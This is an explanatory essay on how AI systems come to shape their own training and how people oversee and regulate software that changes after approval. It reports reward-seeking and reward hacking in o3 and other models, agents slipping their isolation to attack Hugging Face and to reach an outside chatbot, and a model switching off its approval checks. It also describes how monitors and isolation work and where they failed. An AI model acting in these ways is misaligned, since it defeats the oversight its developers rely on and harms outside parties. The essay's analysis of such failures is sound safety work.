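Varied training can also favour general habits over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts at the same kind of task. A trick specific to that task can then earn reinforcement in every attempt. If the attempts are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick is relevant to only ten of them, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards is relevant to all 1,000. In the toy model, even a trait that is very rare at the start can come to dominate if training is varied enough. The variety needed, plotted against the trait's initial rarity on logarithmic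 scales, is close to a straight line, so it grows roughly as a power of that rarity.

The effect of training also depends on how common a trait is at the start. If attempts with the trait succeed 60% of the time and attempts without it succeed 50% of the time, one round of training adds nearly two percentage points to a trait that appears in 10% of attempts, but only 0.2 points to one that appears in 1%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue for paying attention to what a model is like before reinforcement learning begins.

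If these accounts are right, training can satisfy the evolutionary definition without anyone designing it to. But they are mostly models of the process, and a model of how a trait could reinforce itself is not evidence that a particular trait did. Every trait that survives training has also "helped itself" in some sense, so one might object that all of this is just selection. The trait in the third row of the table is less open to this objection because it changes which strategies the model discovers, and so what the model can become.

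In one small experiment, a model affected its own training much more directly. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a model with two billion adjustable numbers on questions that were mostly about itself. After each answer, Zhong asked the model to give itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used that number in training. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but each produced a different model. Some claimed to have feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another learned to say that its answer deserved full marks.

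In this case, the model's behaviour certainly changed what it became, because its own ratings determined how it changed. It is much less clear that any of the resulting personalities were useful to the system, apart from getting high ratings from itself, so the case stops at the second step. Zhong describes it as mostly a toy project.

### Do models learn to please the grader?

Most of this theory is about a trait called *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever person or program scores its answers. A model can seek reward without *reward-hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that considers cheating on a programming test, decides that the grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly.

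The example also shows why reward-seeking is hard to detect, since the model does exactly what an honest one would have done. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, got round this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They wrote fictional news articles, papers and textbook passages, which described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

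grader gap = *r*₁ − *r*₂

Here *r*₁ is how often the first copy used a style when it believed the grader liked it and the users didn't. *r*₂ is how often the second copy used the same style when it believed the reverse. If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the users' preferences more than the grader's.

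The second copy is needed because teaching a model that graders like a style might simply prime the model to use it, or suggest that users like it too. When the grader and the users prefer different styles, the model can satisfy only one of them. Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European regulation in place of the users.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed near zero. Tests of honesty showed a similar pattern. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. The model's belief about what the grader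 rewarded had far more effect on whether it kept its promise in late versions than in early ones.

To check the method, they measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to reward-hack. In the stronger hacker, the gap for one coding style was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

So far, though, the trend comes from one run of one company's model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same approach to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's, which the theory predicts would weaken the effect, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

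Reward-seeking in o3 was probably unspecified, because the developers set out to reward good work, and attention to the grader is one of several ways to get a high score. Some would disagree, since reinforcement learning rewards high scores and the model learned to pursue them. The second step of the test is likely met but unproven, because Højmark and colleagues measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, not how much those beliefs had raised its scores.

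The third step is still an open question. They give one reason to think the answer could be "yes". Developers who train against misbehaviour in a reward-seeking model may only teach it that the grader penalises that misbehaviour, and leave its tendency to follow the grader in place. Reward-seeking would then shape the effect of later training. To test this properly, researchers would have to suppress reward-seeking early in one run, leave it alone in another, and compare what the two models later learned.

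### AI systems that work on AI

All the systems described so far changed themselves or one another. Leading AI companies now also use their models to do research on the next ones. If each new model is a better researcher than the last, this could become the upward spiral that Hayles described.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a known fault to fix in a smaller model, such as deception or flattery. The automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and kept whatever improved the scores. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to work on the same problems for up to eight hours each. The best automated methods beat the human researchers' methods and also worked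 on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the automated researchers the human researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve their results.

People therefore contributed little to the methods, but they had already made the decisions that matter most for the test. They picked the ten faults, chose the benchmarks that defined success, and required the model to keep its general abilities. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks for them existed. Without automatic scoring, an automated researcher has a less clear target, and its mistakes are harder to catch.

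The spiral as a whole doesn't pass even the first step, because speeding up AI research is the purpose of automating it. A particular method that an automated researcher discovers can pass, and it is useful if it works. At the third step, the answer depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the whole company, its discoveries change what it can build next, but that has always been true of research laboratories. If the system is only the model, it cannot yet build on its discoveries by itself, because people decide which results to use and what to train.

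People can reasonably disagree about how much those human decisions matter. An engineer who approves nearly everything a model proposes is directing the work very little, and benchmark scores would not measure this. It would be more informative to record how often people reject or change the models' proposals, and whether those changes make the next model turn out differently.

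## How can people oversee software whose behaviour they cannot foresee?

People can sometimes guarantee that a system won't do certain things even when they can't predict what it will do. Nobody can predict where a dog will wander in a fenced garden, but its owner can be confident that it won't reach the road if the fence has no gaps. Software can also be restricted from outside, and this works even if nobody understands the program. The proofs about the limits of prediction don't rule this out, because they concern what people can learn by analysing a program.

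Limits on a system's behaviour work only if somebody knows where to set them, and for many kinds of harm nobody does. People then have to rely on evidence of how the system has behaved so far. Such evidence can be good, but it stops applying when the system changes, which makes second-order emergence especially hard to oversee.

### A simple controller that can take over

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how engineers keep aircraft, cars and other machines within safe limits. A complex controller outputs each action, and a safety mechanism either lets it through or replaces it. One common design, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, which normally runs the machine, and a monitor that determines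 when to switch to a simpler controller that engineers trust.

A mechanism of this kind, with a person as the "complex controller", saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

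The monitor's job is easier to see with a car heading for a wall, an example that Hobbs and colleagues also use. A car two feet from the wall has not crashed yet, but at 100 miles an hour it is certain to. So the monitor has to check whether the car can still stop. If the brakes can take *a* metres per second off the car's speed every second, a car with speed *v* at distance *d* from the wall can stop in time only if

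*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

With *a* = 8, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. The driver can do anything within this limit, and the monitor brakes when the car is about to cross it. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should add that margin and brake when the wall is still 27 metres away.

This calculation uses no information about the driver, so the same monitor would work for a novice, a neural network or a program that had evolved its own way of steering. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore need not repeat the safety proof when they change the main controller, and that the proof does not get harder as that controller becomes more complex.

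### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine. If a wet road halves the car's deceleration to *a* = 4, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a monitor still set to 8 will brake far too late. The backup also has to work when it takes over. And someone must have chosen the right limit, since a monitor that detects only walls will not brake for pedestrians.

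For complicated machines, engineers often cannot calculate exactly which states are safe, so they use a smaller region that they can prove is safe. This reduces performance, because the monitor intervenes when it doesn't need to. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, try to reduce this loss for mobile robots by choosing among several backup controllers as conditions change. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, say that in the traditional design the backup also keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the neural controller that caused the problem, and retrain it.

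Engineers can even do without a proof that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands.

A group of machines raises a further problem, because whether one of them is safe depends on what the others do. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) handles this with contracts. Each component guarantees something about its own behaviour, assuming that its surroundings behave in a stated way. Emergent behaviour among the components could break these assumptions, and the guarantees would then no longer apply.

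Language-model agents rarely meet these conditions. For example, no formula separates the emails that will cause harm from those that won't. Some limits are still easy to state, such as how much money an agent can spend or which machines it can reach. The aim is to restrict the agent's authority without trying to verify the whole agent, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes for learned controllers.

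In July 2026, OpenAI had a fence of this kind, meant to isolate its agents from one another and from the internet. The gap was Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages. According to a news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the agents left files there for one another and used it to reach the internet. Like the monitor on the wet road, the isolation relied on a wrong model of the system.

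### What clean tests establish

Testing needs no model of the system and no stated limit, only a way to recognise a failure. Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of its uses, independently each time. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

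The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 uses. If people use the program a million times a day, it could still fail 1,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot establish that.

Testing alone therefore cannot show that a failure rate is very low. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation standard, which treats a failure as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

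The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Three thousand tests written by the same five engineers may cover only the situations those engineers thought of. The results are also harder to interpret when a model detects signs that it is being tested, since it may behave differently when those signs are absent.

### When the bound no longer applies

A clean test record describes only the system that was tested, along with the users and other agents it interacted with during the tests. If any of these change, the new combination is untested.

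In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move left. They put both on a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind. The cars blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two ordinary copies. Each driver followed its own rules correctly, so testing either one among drivers like itself would probably have found nothing wrong, although anyone who knew about the training could have predicted the result.

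Small errors can also add up along a chain of agents. In another of their experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A tester who looked at a single rewrite might well accept the average loss of around 6% per rewrite.

In these cases, people made the change, so they could at least know when to test again. In second-order emergence of the evolutionary kind, the system's own behaviour makes the change, and nobody is notified. Suppose engineers run 3,000 tests on agents with empty memories and find no problems. A week later, each agent starts work by reading notes that earlier agents left, including methods that none of the tested agents knew. The test results still hold for agents with empty memories, but none of the agents now starts work with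 an empty memory.

Second-order emergence in the functional sense is less of a problem because results from past runs stay useful as long as the rules do not change.

### Simulating whole populations

If the trouble comes from interactions, the obvious remedy is to test many agents together. Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers were still testing AI systems in isolation, even though the systems would soon interact. They also said they knew of no dangerous collective agency among advanced AI agents, less than a year and a half before the July 2026 incident.

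Simulations of many agents can reveal behaviour that tests of one agent miss. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of language models played a game that rewards cooperation, and later generations could inherit the strategies that had done well. Groups running Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Groups running GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those running Gemini often stayed below 60%. These differences would be hard to guess from one conversation with each model.

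But population tests require many agent runs. Agents that influence one another are not independent, so a simulation with 1,200 agents gives only one trial of how a group of 1,200 behaves. Under the 3/*n* bound, getting the same limit of one failure in 1,000 would take 3,000 simulations without a failure, or 3.6 million agent runs.

Hammond and colleagues suggest saving money by studying a narrow setting and training smaller models to stand in for the large ones. That seems sensible for questions such as how quickly a rumour spreads. It is riskier for questions about what the agents might invent, because a smaller model may not be able to invent the same things. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make a simulation both realistic enough to predict anything and simple enough to run.

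### Releasing in stages

Developers can also find faults that tests miss by releasing the software to a small number of users first. A fault that occurs once in 2,000 uses has about a 22% chance of not appearing in 3,000 tests. In the next 30,000 uses, it would appear about 15 times.

Developers can also use the bound to decide how fast to expand. After *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so a next stage with 10*n* uses should produce at most about 30 failures on average, whether *n* is 3,000 or 3 million. A developer who multiplies use by ten at each stage, and stops when something goes wrong, therefore keeps the expected damage at each stage roughly constant. Going straight from 3,000 tests to a million uses a day risks 1,000 failures on the first day.

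This reasoning fails if the behaviour depends on the number of agents. One extra router could be enough to synchronize Floyd and Jacobson's network, so a small pilot would not have revealed the problem. Hammond and colleagues recommend gradual deployment for AI systems, mainly because many agents run on the same few models and could all fail at once. This is reasonable, but I know of no good measurement of how much harm staged release has prevented.

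OpenAI set out its own stages in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. As 日本時事新聞 summarises the document, the main safeguards change along the way:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
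| Use by employees | Real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Work for outside people and organisations | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters, investigation afterwards |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it believes nobody can yet depend on a model's training alone to prevent harm. Once employees start using the model for real work, OpenAI has to remove most of that isolation. The company calls this a major change in risk, and it is also the first time anyone can see how the model behaves in ordinary use.

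These reviews delay releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards. Nearly all the evidence about how the reviews work comes from OpenAI itself, but the company has begun to let outsiders evaluate its models and monitoring from inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups to do so.

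### Monitoring and stopping

*Runtime monitoring* means checking a system's actions while it runs. It has a clear advantage over earlier tests because it examines the system as it is now, with its memory and the other software it interacts with.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a layered monitor. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's actions, its written reasoning and the sequence of events. The layers help because even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than people can examine properly. If agents take ten million harmless actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day.

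OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

In September 2026, an agent in training used a fault in the network's directory system to send questions to an outside chatbot during a task that involved searching for information. The monitor caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Stopping the work then took about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. This is well beyond 30 minutes, if the alert was serious enough for that rule to apply. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

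OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a halt system of the same name and says that it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the system itself fails, the models' output also stops. This is good design, because an agent or an accident that disabled the system would halt the work instead of letting it continue with no way to stop it.

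However, the 35 seconds cover only the last step. In the September case, most of the delay came between the first human check and the halt, and a faster switch would have saved little time. Stopping is also a safe backup only for some kinds of work. An agent can stop at any moment during a practice exercise, but stopping one halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them unusable, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

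Monitoring does not remove the need for foresight either. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. It now monitors all internal use involving tools. But people still have to decide what counts as suspicious, and agents that developed an unfamiliar way of cooperating might do nothing that meets those criteria.

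### Limiting feedback

Developers can also restrict the feedback that lets a system build on its own behaviour, whereas the measures so far only try to catch the results. Tierra's programs could evolve because they copied themselves, the copies varied and kept their changes, and programs could run one another's code. Removing any one of these features would have prevented much of the behaviour that emerged.

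For AI agents, the corresponding limits are on how many copies can run, what they can remember, whether they can change their own code or weights, and which other agents they can contact. Limits on contact can have a large effect. Suppose one agent starts using a harmful new method, each agent that adopts it tells three others, and half of those adopt it too. The number of new adopters is multiplied by 1.5 each round and reaches about 58 in the tenth. If each agent can contact only one other, the number halves each round, and the method almost certainly dies out.

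Attacks can spread in the same way. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

Hammond and colleagues propose several other limits for important systems. Regulators could require pauses when behaviour crosses some threshold, or a return to earlier strategies. They could also limit how often and how much agents learn from experience, and how many agents interact at once. Financial markets already use pauses. On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, and a temporary halt to trading was part of the response. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms had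 made the crash worse but not caused it.

These limits do not require anyone to predict what the agents will invent. A rule that wipes their memory every night erases harmful methods, but its main drawback is that it erases useful ones too. Agents would have to rediscover every good method each morning, much as the robot Genghis had to learn to walk each time someone switched it on. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents' scores rose less when improved agents could not make the later modifications.

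Some limits also conflict. Hammond and colleagues recommend using a greater variety of models so that they do not all fail together, but their driving experiment shows that agents with different habits can get in each other's way.

A limit also has to hold in practice, and the isolation in July did not. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, but it will miss any that those models cannot find.

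### Testing again after a change

Test results go out of date, so developers have to decide when to test again. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that AI companies' policies commonly set out tests during training and before and after deployment, as well as conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy Californian and European law, covers models after release and in some cases during internal use. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework also defines risk tiers, monitoring requirements and procedures for responding to incidents.

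Testing on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, might be enough for a model whose weights stay the same and whose users change slowly. But the agents in the July incident developed their message board, assignments and joint projects in about five days. For systems like that, it would be better to run new tests when there are signs of change, such as a jump in the number of messages between agents or files that nobody asked for.

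Retesting everything takes a lot of work, since a system that changes every day would need 3,000 fresh tests a day to keep the same bound. Replaying past failures takes less. OpenAI describes rerunning a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model started a second coding session with approval checks switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. Replays provide good evidence that a known problem has become rarer, but little evidence about problems that have not happened yet.

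OpenAI eventually wants a *safety case* for each major training run, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can match the rigour of those industries, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An aircraft's safety case stays valid for a long time because the aircraft stays the same. A safety case for an adaptive system would also need an argument about how the system can change, and at present only hard limits on feedback seem able to support that argument.

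### The value of unforeseen behaviour

Removing all unforeseen behaviour would arguably remove much of the value of adaptive software, since people use learning systems largely because they cannot write down the solution themselves. Steels's robots would have taken ten times as long without their trail. Hammond and colleagues note that letting programs improve by competing against each other was critical to AlphaGo's success in surpassing the best human players of the board game Go. They also expect agents that adapt while in use to have a competitive advantage, so a company that forbade adaptation could lose customers to one that allowed it.

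This is a good argument against trying to make every action predictable, but a much weaker one against setting limits on a system. The F-16's safety system leaves the flying to pilots, most of whom will never notice it. Ronald and Sipper's engineer could accept "unsurprising surprise" from the rubbish-collecting robot because its failures stayed within known bounds. The best limits restrict what a system can affect and leave it free to choose its methods. Steels could have kept his robots within a fixed distance of their vehicle with little loss of performance, provided the rocks were within that distance, whereas without their crumbs the robots would have lost most of their speed.

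The objection is stronger where useful and dangerous behaviour depend on the same freedom. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a team like that would achieve little if its members could not share what they found. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also depended on doing so. OpenAI cites such large teams as a reason for stricter isolation during research, so for now it lets the agents talk to each other and tries to keep them away from everything else.

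## How does the law treat software that changes after approval, and who answers for it?

An approval covers a product as it was when it was assessed. This works well for a kettle, because every unit follows the approved design and stays the same product as it ages. Software that learns in use can become a different product without anybody redesigning it. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much change an approval can cover, and who pays or takes the blame when software causes harm that nobody foresaw.

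### Change under the EU AI Act

The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act includes software that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", according to the text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The Act's most detailed duties fall on the providers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under their own name.

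Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the uses listed as high-risk, with no outside body involved.

A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's explanatory *Recital 128* sets a lower threshold by covering any change that "may affect" compliance. The difference matters for emergent behaviour because, when a new behaviour first appears, the provider often knows only that it may affect compliance.

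As an exception, a change to a system that keeps learning is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the first assessment. For example, a provider could document that its software will retrain every month on recent applications and that its accuracy will stay within stated limits. The monthly retraining would then need no new assessment.

The Act also restricts one way a system can build on its own behaviour. Article 15 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that in such feedback loops, a system's outputs shift the data it later receives. For example, if a lender's software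 wrongly refuses everyone from one district, it receives no data on whether those people would have repaid, so retraining cannot correct the mistake.

This rule is the closest the Act comes to addressing second-order emergence in the evolutionary sense, but it covers only biased outputs, so a loop that spread a dangerous method without bias might fall outside it. It is also unclear whether agents "continue to learn" when they read one another's notes but their weights stay the same.

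Two other duties do not depend on anyone having foreseen the behaviour:

- **Human oversight.** Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
- **Monitoring after sale.** Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* gives the duty to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. As CMS notes, this includes its interaction with other AI systems where relevant.

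These duties suit emergent behaviour better than the rules on modification do, although someone still has to recognise the behaviour as a problem.

### Which EU duties apply now

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

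| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most prohibited practices | February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

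The amendment postponed the rules on oversight and feedback loops, among others. It did not postpone the articles on reassessment and on monitoring after sale, but these seem to apply to few systems until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect.

Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. This rule suits adaptive software poorly, because a system that learns can change its behaviour a great deal without any change to its design. A provider could argue that such a system remains exempt however much its behaviour changes.

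The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the high-risk rules would probably not have covered them even if those rules had been in force.

### Permitted changes to a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to submit a device for review again after a significant change, which makes frequent retraining expensive. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA review future changes along with the original device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

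The FDA's 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe each planned modification, explain how they will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. Changes within an authorised plan need no new submission, but they must keep the device within its intended use.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. The software helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. It assesses the quality of the live image, shows the user how to move the probe, and records when the image is good enough. In one of the studies behind the authorisation, eight nurses who were not ultrasound specialists used the software, and five cardiologists judged their images.

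The plan for Caption Guidance covered changes to its algorithms and set out how its maker, Caption Health, would test them. Suppose the company wanted to retrain the part that judges image quality. With an invented pass mark, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company collects new scans and keeps some of them out of the training data.
2. It retrains the software on the rest.
3. It tests the new version on the scans it kept back. The plan might require the software to agree with cardiologists about at least 90% of the images.
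4. If the new version passes, the company documents the change and releases it. If it fails, the company cannot release it under the plan.

A version that diagnosed heart disease would fall outside the plan, however accurate it was, because the software's intended use is to help people take images.

### Behaviour that nobody could list

Both systems work well for changes that someone can describe beforehand. A provider can say that accuracy may vary between two limits, or that the software will learn from a new kind of scanner. But nobody could have listed hyper-parasites as a permitted change to Tierra before parasites appeared.

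If a provider wrote a very broad plan, such as "the system may adopt any method that improves its score", an assessor could not test it, because it would permit methods that do not exist yet. But much of what an adaptive system does would fall outside a narrow plan. If a new assessment takes three months and the system's behaviour changes every week, each assessment is about 13 changes out of date when it is finished.

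A planned change can also have effects that the plan does not test for, as emergent misalignment shows. A company that retrains a medical assistant under an approved plan might check its accuracy on medical questions but miss a change in how it answers unrelated ones.

Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes. When a system changes through its own emergent behaviour, no new company takes over, so responsibility presumably stays with the original provider. That provider may not know about the change, because there is nobody to report it.

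A better plan for such systems would list limits on what they can affect, instead of listing their behaviours. Both legal frameworks allow for this, but a system could stay within its limits and still perform badly. For example, a medical device could give bad advice without reaching beyond its own network.

### Product liability for unexpected behaviour

Approval rules are meant to prevent harm, while liability rules determine who pays for it afterwards. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. The manufacturer's liability is *strict*, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

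A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning or gain new features after sale. The Directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

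Suppose a household robot learns that it can open a stair gate by bumping into it, then falls downstairs onto a child. Nobody programmed the robot to open gates, and it did not do so when it left the factory. Under the old rules, the manufacturer could have argued that the defect arose after the sale. The new Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software still within the manufacturer's control, including software the manufacturer can update.

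The manufacturer might instead argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The Directive keeps this defence, although member states can restrict it. Whether it succeeds may depend on how the defect is described. Perhaps nobody could have discovered the robot's habit of opening gates, but the manufacturer knew from the start that the robot could learn unsafe habits and that nothing limited where it went. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports treating that ability to learn unsafe habits without such a limit as the defect, but courts have yet to decide such a case under the new rules.

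The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. This could greatly help people injured by trained models, who have little hope of tracing an action to particular numbers in a neural network.

Learning can count as a substantial modification under the Directive. Under its recitals, the product then counts as newly marketed from the date of the change, which restarts the ten-year period in which people can normally claim. This deals with adaptive products more directly than the AI Act does, though someone would have to establish when the change happened.

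However, only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive. They can claim for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property or data they use purely for work. A company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal route.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested experimental technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI disputes the case. According to an AI-generated summary on The Straits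 Times' page, the company replied that it is working on misaligned model activity and that "every major AI lab" faces the problem.

"Entirely foreseeable" seems to fit the general risk better than the specific events. Probably no one predicted the agents' message board or an attack on that particular company, but it takes much less foresight to expect that agents in a hacking test might attack an outside system if their isolation failed.

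California's negligence law generally requires only the less demanding kind of foresight. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left the road and hit a man in a telephone booth, and he sued the companies responsible for the booth. The California Supreme Court held that only the general character of the event had to be foreseeable, not its precise nature or how it happened. It left a jury to decide whether the crash met that test. Some of the state's claims against OpenAI may not depend on negligence, but the same distinction is likely to matter in arguments about what OpenAI should have expected.

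A simple calculation shows why a developer can have good reason to take precautions against acts that it cannot list. A well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand treats someone as careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose an agent could reach an outside system in 10,000 ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance. No single one is worth worrying about, but the chance that at least one happens is about 1%. If the loss would be $100 million, a barrier that blocked all of them would be worth up to $1 million, even if nobody could name more than a few.

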